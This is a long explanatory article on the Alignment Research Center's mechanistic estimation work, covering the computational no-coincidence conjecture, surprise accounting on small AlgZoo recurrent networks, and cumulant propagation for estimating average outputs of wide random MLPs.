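The 99% figure allows V to accept some circuits that don't have property P. Without this allowance, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false.

NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" can be quickly checked, given the right evidence. For example, if the question is whether a logic puzzle has a solution, the evidence is a solution. coNP is defined the same way, but for a "no". Gowers's example of a question in both classes is whether a number n has a factor below k. Such a factor proves the "yes", and a complete list of n's prime factors, all at least k, proves the "no". But nobody knows a form of short evidence that can prove, for every logic puzzle without a solution, that no solution exists.

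Neyman shows how to turn any puzzle with n true-or-false variables into a reversible circuit. The circuit's input has three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The circuit changes nothing if x solves the puzzle, and flips every bit of z otherwise. An input ending in n zeros therefore gives an output ending in n zeros only if x is a solution, so the circuit has property P exactly when the puzzle has no solution. If V never accepted a circuit wrongly, its advice would give every unsolvable puzzle a short proof that it is unsolvable.

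The ARC researchers also believe that NP and coNP are different. They think their conjecture could still be true because V only has to be right about typical circuits, which is much easier than being right about all of them. A circuit built from a puzzle looks nothing like a random one, so V may accept it whether or not the puzzle has a solution. In the discussion below *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC suggests that V could start by counting the gates of each type and accept any circuit with very unusual proportions.

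V probably can't avoid some mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible structure. Of the settings of those 2n bits, 2<sup>n</sup> end in n zeros, and each has a 2<sup>−n</sup> chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. On average one setting does this, and the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. If nothing visible distinguishes the 37% of these circuits that have property P from the rest, V has to accept them all, including those without P.

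The advice is therefore weaker than a certificate from a sound method. It is evidence that the circuit has some structure that could produce property P. Anyone choosing the circuit could pick one that V wrongly accepts, and a trained network isn't chosen at random either.

### Random neural networks

The same idea can work for neural networks only if random networks also behave like random functions. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, work out when they do. Their networks are very wide, with random weights drawn from a bell curve and scaled so that signals neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. Dunbar and Aaronson follow two different inputs through the layers and calculate the correlation k between their signals. Each layer changes it to

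new k = c₀ + c₁k + c₂k² + c₃k³ + …

The coefficients are never negative, add up to 1, and depend on the activation function, which is the function each neuron applies. The first coefficient, c₀, is the square of the function's average divided by the average of its square, with both averages taken over a bell curve. If c₀ is positive, unrelated signals become correlated after one layer. If c₀ is zero and the function is nonlinear, the correlation shrinks towards zero with depth.

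ReLU outputs are never negative, so their average is positive. By this formula, two signals with a correlation of 0.5 have a correlation of about 0.74 after three ReLU layers. If 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, is subtracted from every ReLU output, the average is zero and the correlation falls to about 0.29 after three layers.

Dunbar and Aaronson conclude that a network's outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when its activation function is nonlinear and has an average output of zero over inputs that follow a bell curve. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve through zero, meets this condition, but ReLU and its smoother variant GeLU meet it only after a shift. The result relies on an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width. The remaining dependence is larger than in random reversible circuits, where it is exponentially small. Networks might have to be exponentially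 wide to make it that small.

They also state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks of width n, but take no position on whether it is true. The inputs are all strings of n entries that are each 1 or −1, and the property meant to be surprising is that no input makes all n outputs negative. But each of the 2<sup>n</sup> inputs has a 2<sup>−n</sup> chance of making every output negative, so if the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have the property by luck. The checker would have to accept all of them, which contradicts the 99% condition. Considering only half of the outputs would fix this, because about 2<sup>n/2</sup> inputs should make that whole half negative in a random network.

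Even a corrected version would cover only networks with random weights. One commenter on ARC's post sketched a version for transformers in which the surprising property is a low average error at predicting text. This version has the same flaw as ARC's early draft about circuits that always output 1, because a checker could estimate the average error from a sample of texts.

### Candidate counterexamples

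Some mathematical truths may have no reason behind them. On Edge, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposes that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five, and that nobody can prove this. The digits of large powers of two look random, so the chance of a match shrinks roughly tenfold with each extra digit. Once someone has checked the small cases, a later match is extremely unlikely. Even if Dyson is right, his example doesn't contradict Gowers's principle, because the lack of a match isn't a surprising coincidence.

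A commenter on ARC's post makes a stronger objection. Some patterns hold for a very long time before they break, and some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. The commenter thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if no statement combined the two, and expects any system of informal reasons to have gaps, just as systems of proof do. The commenter also cites Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that there is often no simpler explanation of what a program does than running it. This resembles the irreducibility objection to explaining networks.

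Hilton, who works at ARC, replies that a fact is less surprising if one could have made many similar statements. Ten bits can specify 1,024 statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance, and there need not be a reason for any of them. Property P is different because it should not occur by chance in any large circuit. This answers the examples of arbitrary programs, but it doesn't show that one checker can recognise every kind of structure that might produce P.

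Still, it is hard to build a specific counterexample. Suppose someone used a cipher or an unproved statement in number theory to design large circuits with property P. If a short program could quickly print each circuit, V could accept that program as advice. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in 500 random circuits has a description even ten bits shorter than its full list of gates. V could therefore accept every circuit with such a program and still meet the 99% condition. This advice would not explain why the circuit has property P. ARC acknowledges that its conjecture might be true for unsatisfying reasons.

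Cryptographers are trying to make circuits whose structure nobody can see. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes local mixing, which makes a circuit reversible, adds junk gates and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different ones that do the same thing. Buterin calls it a "wild and risky bet", since many similar attempts have failed. If it works, someone could scramble the circuit that flips every bit until no outsider could tell why it has property P.

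The scrambled circuit would not be a counterexample, because whoever scrambled it could keep a record of every replacement. With that record as advice, V could check each small replacement and trace the circuit back to the original. The conjecture requires only that suitable advice exists, even if nobody could find it from the scrambled circuit alone.

### Neither proved nor refuted

According to ARC, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. There is little evidence for it. Neyman reports that when ARC generated small random circuits with property P, the reason each one had the property was immediately obvious, but such experiments can't settle whether the same is true of large ones.

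Nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation by early December 2026, and either would be difficult. ARC thinks the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't prove the conjecture, because a proof would have to show that no circuit has property P by sheer luck. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that a refutation would prove that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ, which would settle one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If NP and coNP were equal, a checker that never made mistakes would exist and the conjecture would be true.

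The same post proves that, under an extra assumption about how one can translate other problems into circuits, the conjecture implies a stronger version in which V wrongly accepts as small a share of random circuits as one likes. The computation needed for checking may grow exponentially as that share shrinks. The post's author leans towards thinking that the conjecture is false. ARC's researchers find the stronger version plausible but don't see why the extra assumption should hold.

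However, an internal OpenAI model has found a counterexample to a related ARC conjecture, as Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. ARC had conjectured that a mechanistic estimate can always do strictly better than sampling, by an amount corresponding to a logarithmic speedup. The counterexample, which ARC verified in Lean, disproves a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator looks up parts of the computation, and makes the main version very likely false. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimate to do at least as well as sampling.

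ARC had hoped to use the stronger conjecture as a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic". After it failed, Hilton and colleagues were less hopeful of finding any simple substitute, but only slightly less confident in the ideas behind the conjecture. The no-coincidence conjecture also expresses an informal belief in formal terms, so a refutation might only expose a flaw in ARC's wording. Neyman wrote in 2025 that if the conjecture proved false for a deeper reason, ARC might lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction.

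## Small recurrent networks scored in bits

The no-coincidence conjecture, if true, guarantees only that an explanation exists. Someone who has found an explanation of a particular circuit or network also needs to know whether it leaves any structure unexplained. In 2024, ARC proposed a test for this called surprise accounting, which scores explanations in bits. It has since applied the test to trained networks small enough to print on one page. ARC considers a network with 10 weights fully understood and one with 32 weights more or less understood, but it has not managed to understand one with 432.

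### Counting surprise

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A coin that lands heads carries one bit, ten heads in a row carry ten, and something that was certain to happen carries none. ARC scores an explanation by adding two amounts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts the coincidences in it, such as two weights being equal for no known reason. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who knows the explanation. These resemble the length of a compact proof and the looseness of its bound, but both surprises are in bits, so they can be added. Anything that follows logically from what the explanation already contains adds no surprise, however long the deduction.

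### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. In its top half, the inputs feed four gates, which feed two more, which feed one. The bottom half has the same shape and uses the same inputs. A final gate combines the two halves. Every gate is an AND or an OR, and some connections contain a NOT, which reverses the signal. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

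Without any explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

The NOTs also follow a pattern. Each gate input in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. Where the circuit's inputs enter, exactly one of the two partners has a NOT. Everywhere else, both have one or neither does. There are 15 such pairs, counting the two inputs to the final gate, so stating the pattern takes 15 bits. Partners therefore tend to have opposite values. Their correlation is −1 at the start and halves with each layer of gates, because nobody has yet noticed a pattern in the ANDs and ORs. At the final gate it is −0.125, which raises the chance of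 TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This takes 7 bits, one for each of the seven pairs of gates. Together with the pattern of NOTs, it makes the bottom half the opposite of the top half. One of the two is therefore always TRUE, so the output is always TRUE.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
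|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR | 1 | 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The final OR and the NOTs | 1 + 15 = 16 | 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The final OR, the NOTs, and the ANDs and ORs | 16 + 7 = 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOTs adds 15 bits and saves 15.08, a net saving of only 0.08 bits. Its value becomes clear only when someone also notices the pattern of ANDs and ORs. A search that kept only large improvements could have dropped the NOT pattern and missed the full explanation.

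The explanation that scores 23 bits is also a proof, but ARC doesn't require one.

### When a table counts as an explanation

One could also "explain" the circuit by listing its output for every input. The list leaves no uncertainty about the outputs, but each of its 256 entries takes one bit, so the total is still 256 bits. This is a poor explanation because another scores 23 bits.

For other behaviour, a table may be the best explanation possible. Suppose a network has memorised the birthdays of 100 people. Each is one of 365 days, so a table takes about 850 bits. If nothing else about these people predicts their birthdays, no explanation scores lower, and the table is good enough by ARC's standard. If a network has instead learned which numbers up to 1,000 are even, a table takes 1,000 bits, and an explanation of how the network uses the last digit should take far fewer. Surprise accounting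 therefore allows for behaviour that can't be compressed, and an explanation only has to include whatever regularities there are.

To tell whether any are left, ARC compares the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. Picking one candidate out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of optimisation. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it in reversed form and joining the halves with an OR. This construction fixed the 23 features that the explanation lists, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation, except by chance.

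ARC considers a trained network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. If the total is higher, the explanation probably attributes to chance something that training produced. A computer can also minimise a score in bits. In 2024, ARC suggested starting with a generic explanation and adjusting its free parameters by gradient descent, the method that also trains networks, until the total surprise is as low as possible.

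### Finding the second-largest number

ARC's AlgZoo is a collection of small networks, each with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC released it in January 2026 because it thought researchers had put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. Language models can easily do the same tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model fully should first be able to understand these small networks.

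The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and update a short list of values, the hidden state. With h for the hidden state and x for the number just read, each step is

new h = ReLU(A × h + B × x)

After the last number, a third set of weights, C, turns the hidden state into one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. With d neurons and n numbers, A has d² weights, B has d and C has n × d.

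| Numbers in the sequence | Neurons | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% |

The inputs are independent random numbers from a normal distribution. They can take any value, so checking every possible input, as Gross and colleagues did for Max-of-K, is impossible.

### Ten weights and six regions

With only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller. ARC's analysis of the trained network led to a hand-built version that is always right. Its neurons start at zero, and at each step they become

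new h₁ = ReLU(x − h₁ + h₂)
new h₂ = ReLU(−x + h₁ − h₂)

The score for the first position is h₁ − h₂, and the score for the second is h₂ − h₁. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first step and 2 and 0 after the second. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network works in nearly the same way, but its weights are not such neat numbers. As with the networks in the section on solver certificates, its output is a linear formula once we fix which neurons are on. After the first number, one neuron is on, depending on whether the number is positive or negative. After the second, either neuron or both may be on. This divides the plane of possible inputs into six regions, which meet at the origin like slices of a cake. In each of them, the second position's score minus the first's is

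a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers, and a₀ and a₁ are positive coefficients that differ from region to region. The network is right if this difference is positive whenever x₀ is larger and negative whenever x₁ is larger.

Four of the regions lie entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁. In two of them a₀ is larger than a₁, and in the other two a₁ is larger, as needed for the answer to be right everywhere in the region. The line runs through the remaining two regions, where the network is right near the line only if a₀ and a₁ are almost equal. They agree to about 1 part in 2<sup>11</sup> (2,048).

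That leaves a thin wedge of wrong answers in each of these two regions. Each wedge has an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian, so together they cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full turn of 2π. Every direction from the origin is equally likely, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured. This calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

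ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- **14 bits** for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- **4 bits** for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions away from the line.
- **22 bits** for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions, at 11 bits each.

Before counting bits, ARC rescaled the neurons so that the weights in B were all 1 or −1. This adds nothing to the count because any network of this design can be rescaled this way without changing its output. Almost no surprise remains after the calculation, so the total is about 40 bits.

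The 4 bits seem to be counted twice, because only one neuron is on at the end in the regions away from the line, so the sizes of the weights in A already determine which coefficient is larger. Without those 4 bits, the total would be about 36. Judging either total requires knowing how many bits of optimisation training applied, which nobody has measured. ARC considers 40 plausible because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, and describes itself as "relatively comfortable" in claiming a full understanding.

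### Why a list of regions outgrows the weights

The bits of optimisation can't exceed the number of bits in the weights. A 320-bit file, enough for ten 32-bit weights, can encode at most 2<sup>320</sup> different networks, so choosing one takes at most 320 bits. The surprise in an explanation that meets ARC's standard therefore never exceeds the number of bits in the weights, even if the network works entirely by memorisation.

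ARC calls its analysis of the 10-weight network "brute force" because it checks the regions almost one by one. This is acceptable for six regions, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, which for a recurrent network means the number of steps. The 432-weight network has 16 neurons that can each be on or off at each of ten steps. That allows 2<sup>160</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>48</sup>, though most of them can't occur. Even if only one in 10<sup>40</sup> did, more than 100 million regions would need checking, and each would take at least one bit. The weights, at 32 bits each, take fewer than 14,000 bits in total.

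A list of regions would give the exact accuracy, but by this measure it would explain very little. Each region where the network gets the right answer would appear as a separate coincidence, although the same 432 weights produce the right answers in all of them. Making the list would also take far more computation than sampling.

### Symmetries in the 32-weight network

ARC no longer accepts a full list of regions as an explanation once a network has four neurons and takes three numbers as input. Its researchers instead looked for approximate symmetries, which let one check replace several.

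In the hand-built network for two numbers, reversing the signs of both inputs makes the neurons swap values and the two scores change places. The three regions where the first number is positive therefore mirror the three where it is negative, so only three regions need checking. A trained network is only approximately symmetric. Using the symmetry still reduces both computation and surprise, but it adds an error to the estimate, and each near-equality between weights that the explanation relies on adds some surprise back.

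George Robinson and Jacob Hilton analyzed the 32-weight network in two sets of notes that ARC published with the collection. Hilton gives two estimates of its accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. He tested the estimates on noisy copies of the network, as Gabriel Wu did for Max-of-K, and they were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than for the smaller one. The analysis again led to a better hand-built network, with 99.99% accuracy instead of 98.5%.

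### A running maximum in the 432-weight network

With ten numbers and 16 neurons, ARC's researchers gave up on checking regions and looked for neurons with a recognisable job. They found five, numbered 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, that receive almost nothing from the other eleven. The weights between these five are close to 1, −1 or 0. If we treat them as exact, the neurons work as follows:

- Neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.
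- Neuron 7 holds the gap between the latest number and the largest so far.
- Neuron 6 holds the same gap, but ignores the number just before the latest.
- Neuron 1 also holds this gap, but ignores the number two places before the latest.

For the sequence 3, 5, 1, 4, they take these values:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
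| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After the final 4, neuron 7 holds 1 because the maximum is 5. Neuron 1 leaves out the 5 and holds 0 because 4 is the largest remaining number. Maxima that leave out one number are useful for this task because the maximum without the largest number is the second-largest. ARC's researchers extended the idea to a hand-built network with 22 neurons that computes all ten such maxima and is right 99% of the time.

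ARC gives three reasons why this doesn't amount to an explanation of the trained network. Most of the other eleven neurons have far fewer weights near zero, so the same approach explains little about them. The researchers also could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the hand-built one, which has six more. Finally, the weights are only approximately 1, −1 or 0, and nobody has worked out how much error this causes. The error grows for neurons that build on others, as neuron 1 does.

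Knowing what these five neurons do isn't enough to estimate the network's accuracy, even roughly enough to distinguish 95% from 60%. Many interpretability papers stop at about this point, where a reader would probably feel that they understood part of the network. ARC expects that an adequate estimate would have to combine this kind of analysis with the use of symmetries, and that a program would have to carry out most of the estimation.

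### What readers found

Two readers worked on the 432-weight network in the comments below ARC's post. One found that a simple formula predicts the signals that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the hidden state. The formula uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared, and it accounts for 99.2% of the variation. The reader had only a partial idea of how the weights produce this pattern, and had not worked out how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

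Keane, the other reader, went further and found that removing almost any neuron badly damages accuracy, so the network uses nearly all of them. As the network reads more numbers, its hidden state moves along a spiral, and the output weights turn the state's angle into a position. A correction about a quarter as large depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Keane also found that the neurons switch on and off in a fairly fixed pattern after a large number arrives, so for each pair of positions he could replace the remaining steps with a single linear formula.

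Another commenter asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, using correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed in runs. Keane replied with further analysis but no such estimate. One of his experiments suggests why such an estimate is hard. The network was always right when he set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, so its mistakes must come from interference by the other eight numbers. An estimate of the accuracy has to predict that interference, which his linear formulas leave out.

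### The open challenge

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-weight network's accuracy from its structure, as precisely as sampling does with the same amount of computation. It considers this easier than fully understanding the network, but would still call it a major breakthrough. Sampling can estimate the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points from 1,000 runs, and each run takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications. To match that, a method would have to analyse the 432 weights in about three million multiplications, which is very little computation.

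A single estimate could be right by chance, so ARC suggests testing a method on many copies of the network, with enough noise added to their weights to change the accuracy noticeably. Retraining the network from different random starting points is a better test but takes more compute. AlgZoo includes five more networks of the same design for this purpose.

Nobody appears to have met the challenge publicly by early December 2026. In a comment below *Returning to ARC* that summer, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone", and that he didn't think any existing interpretability method could handle them. Someone replied that they had already done it with a tool called ATLAS, and posted a summary written by an AI model. According to the summary, the 432-weight network makes mistakes only when two numbers adjacent in rank are too close together, and adding up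 these cases gives an accuracy of exactly 0.953019. The public can't check the claim because the code is in a private repository, though the commenter offered to show it to ARC's staff.

The summary itself gives a reason for doubt, because it reports that the calculated accuracy exactly equals a figure obtained by sampling. Sampling has a random error, and it would take more than 100 billion runs to expect agreement to six decimal places. An exact match is more likely if the tool sorted the mistakes from a single sample into categories and added them up again. That would be a useful description of the mistakes, but it would still rely on sampling. The summary also doesn't include how much computation the method needs, which is what the challenge is about.

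Even a public entry might be hard to judge without a formal definition of "mechanistic". Hilton and colleagues point out that quasi-Monte Carlo methods often beat random sampling without being mechanistic. These methods still run the network on chosen inputs, but spread the inputs more evenly. Such a method might meet the numerical target without explaining anything about the network, so someone would have to check how an entry works. The missing definition also makes it harder to hand the problem to AI systems, which Hilton and colleagues find are much better at working with purely formal goals.

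ARC has also opened a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026). It is separate from the AlgZoo challenge and uses much larger networks, with 256 neurons in each of eight hidden layers. Their weights are random, so entrants don't have to find structure learned in training.

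## Wide random networks: averages computed from the weights alone

Neural networks start with random weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s default assumption of independence should work best at that point, because training has not yet created any structure that would violate it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, show that for wide random networks, an estimate of the expected output deduced from the weights can be many times more efficient than sampling. (Wilson Wu, the first author, is a different person from Gabriel Wu, who estimated the Max-of-K network's accuracy.) ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this result to the first step of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder second step.

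### The network and the average

The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plainest kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a ReLU to every result. A last matrix then produces the outputs:

M(x) = W<sub>L+1</sub> ReLU(W<sub>L</sub> … ReLU(W<sub>2</sub> ReLU(W<sub>1</sub>x)))

The network has L hidden layers of width n, meaning n neurons each. Every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common starting point for training ReLU networks. Each input is a list of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the task is to find the average of each output over all such inputs.

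This average is for one particular network. Averaged over all random networks, it would be zero, because each weight is as likely to be negative as positive. But in a single wide network with one hidden layer, the average of an output is typically about 0.8 above or below zero, so an estimator has to use the weights.

With one hidden layer, the average outputs can be computed exactly from the weights. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of inputs that follow a bell curve, so the sum also follows a bell curve. Its standard deviation σ is the square root of the sum of the neuron's squared weights. The average of the ReLU of this sum is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, and multiplying these averages by the last matrix gives the average outputs. This takes about as many multiplications as running the network once. Sampling would still have an error of about 1% of an output's usual spread after 10,000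 runs.

The method fails when the network has a second hidden layer, because the outputs of the first ReLUs are never negative and so don't follow a bell curve, and because neurons with the same inputs are correlated.

### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues track these complications with cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means. The second-order ones are the variances, which measure how much each neuron's value spreads around its mean, and the covariances, which measure how much two neurons' values rise and fall together. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, including patterns that involve three neurons at once. For a bell curve, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

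Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced cumulant propagation in 2022. It works through the network one operation at a time, without running it on any input:

1. Choose the highest order to track, K.
2. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are zero.
3. At each weight matrix, compute the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step is exact. For example, the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means.
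4. At each ReLU, approximate the cumulants of the results.
5. After the last matrix, return the means.

The fourth step uses a Hermite expansion, which rewrites a function as a sum of standard polynomials: 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. If z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the expansion begins

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + …

These polynomials are useful because, when z follows a bell curve, they are uncorrelated with one another. For two such neurons with covariance c, only matching terms contribute to the covariance of their ReLUs:

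Cov = 0.25c + 0.0796c² + 0.0066c⁴ + …

### One layer with small numbers

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons that receive

z₁ = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂
z₂ = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂

Each sum has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Their covariance is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. After the ReLUs, each neuron has a mean of 0.399. The first two terms of the series give a covariance of 0.0700 + 0.0062 = 0.0762, and the exact value is 0.0763.

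A variance is the covariance of a neuron with itself, so the same series applies with c = 1. Two terms then give 0.330, about 3% below the true 0.341. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so the omitted terms shrink as the width grows. A neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink, so the error doesn't either. The same problem affects every higher cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once.

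Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately, by expanding powers of the ReLU. For the variance, they expand its square, which gives exactly 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. When K is odd, they also track one extra number, a total taken from the next order up. With K = 1, this is the sum of all the variances. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

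Suppose a neuron in the second layer receives the first neuron's output minus half the second's. Its mean is 0.399 − 0.199, or about 0.2, and its variance is 0.341 + 0.25 × 0.341 − 0.0763 = 0.350. If we treat this sum as a bell curve, the average after its ReLU is 0.349. The true average is 0.296, so the estimate is 18% too high. A sum of two terms is far from a bell curve. A sum of 256 is much closer, and the third and fourth cumulants can correct part of the remaining difference.

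### Why this beats sampling

Averaging over N runs gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/N, and each run takes about n² multiplications per layer. Sampling therefore takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε².

Tracking means and covariances (K = 2) takes time proportional to n³, about as long as n runs of the network. Its mean squared error is proportional to 1/n², and sampling would need about n² runs to match that. Ignoring constant factors, at a width of 256 the method is as accurate as sampling with 65,536 runs but takes only as long as 256 runs.

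Each further order divides the error by about n, but in the basic algorithm it also multiplies the cost by n. The third-order cumulants of a layer with 256 neurons form a table of nearly 17 million numbers, and the fourth-order ones a table of more than four billion. Wu and colleagues found a way to store these tables as products of smaller ones, which saves a factor of n from the third order on. They prove one theorem about the basic version and another about this factorised one:

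| Method | Mean squared error | Time | Range of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | ε² | n²/ε² | Any |
| Basic cumulant propagation | ε² | n²/ε² | ε may shrink no faster than a fixed power of 1/n |
| Factorised cumulant propagation | ε² | n/ε² | As above, and ε² must be at most about 1/n² |

The basic version matches sampling, and the factorised version is faster by a factor of n. Both theorems hold the number of layers fixed as the width grows and leave out constant factors, so they don't show how wide a network must be before the advantage appears. The error is averaged over random networks, so the error on a particular network could be much larger. The proofs also require polynomial activation functions, and ReLU isn't a polynomial. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to ReLU, but for now the evidence for ReLU comes from experiments.

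### What the experiments found

The team tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order. They took the true averages from about 17 billion runs per network and compared methods by the number of arithmetic operations each used.

With four hidden layers and a width of 256, the paper's best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was around 1,000-fold with two hidden layers. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Results for the GELU and tanh activation functions were similar to those for ReLU.

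The advantage was larger for rare events. The team replaced the last ReLU with a step that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They compared the third-order algorithm with 5,695 sampled runs, which take about as much computation. If an event's probability is well below 1 in 5,695, most sets of 5,695 runs contain no case of it, and a set that contains one makes the event look far too common. Guessing zero then has a lower mean squared error than sampling. The third-order algorithm was still within 30% of the true value for probabilities of about 2 in a million, 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695. It beat sampling and three other methods for probabilities down to about 2 in 100 million.

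The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so one can also use them for training. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by adjusting the small network's weights to reduce the estimated difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on sampled inputs. A likely reason is that training changes the weights, and the method has good guarantees only while they are random.

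### Depth, running time and random weights

The approximations at each ReLU carry over into later layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)<sup>K</sup>. Going from 4 to 32 hidden layers at a width of 256 would raise this limit 64-fold for K = 2 and 512-fold for K = 3. Sampling's error, measured the same way, doesn't depend on depth. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimate can match sampling when the depth grows in proportion to the width, or when the width stays fixed and the required error keeps shrinking.

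Counting operations also makes the method look faster than it is. On real hardware it often takes longer than sampling, because many small steps between the matrix multiplications take up most of the time. The Alignment Research Center says it didn't seriously try to speed up these steps and expects that more work on the code would help.

The most serious limit is that the weights must be random. Training can make a few high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that tracks only the lowest orders would miss them. ARC hopes to identify them using advice recorded during training.

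### Incompressible weights with predictable averages

A network with four hidden layers and a width of 256 has 327,680 weights. If the weights are truly random, the list of them almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. (In practice, a computer generates the weights from a short seed, but cumulant propagation never uses the seed and would work just as well on truly random weights.) These networks are therefore about as irreducible as a network can be, and no short explanation could reproduce what they do on every input.

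Their average outputs are nevertheless easier to calculate than to measure. The calculation uses every weight, and for K = 2 its record of each layer is a table of covariances with as many entries as the layer's weight matrix, so it isn't short in the irreducibility objection's sense. A person would learn almost nothing from reading the calculation. Like the cubic proof for Max-of-K, it reduces the number of times the network has to be run, but unlike that proof, it gives no guarantee for any single network.

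The calculation also answers only one question, and finding the output for a particular input still requires running the network. But most questions about safety or accuracy concern averages and probabilities. Averaging over inputs removes most of the detail that makes random weights impossible to compress, so a network that can't be compressed may still be predictable on a given question.

Edoardo Manino's logic-puzzle networks are the reverse case, because understanding them completely doesn't make them any easier to verify. The length of a network's shortest description doesn't determine how hard it is to answer a question about the network. Randomness can help even with such puzzles. Hilton and colleagues report a mechanistic estimator that beats sampling at estimating what fraction of all possible assignments solve a randomly generated one.

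This weakens the irreducibility objection but doesn't refute it. Random weights are a favourable case because the effects that the algorithm ignores mostly cancel out. In a trained network they may not cancel out, and then the estimate can be wrong no matter how carefully the algorithm handles the low orders.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

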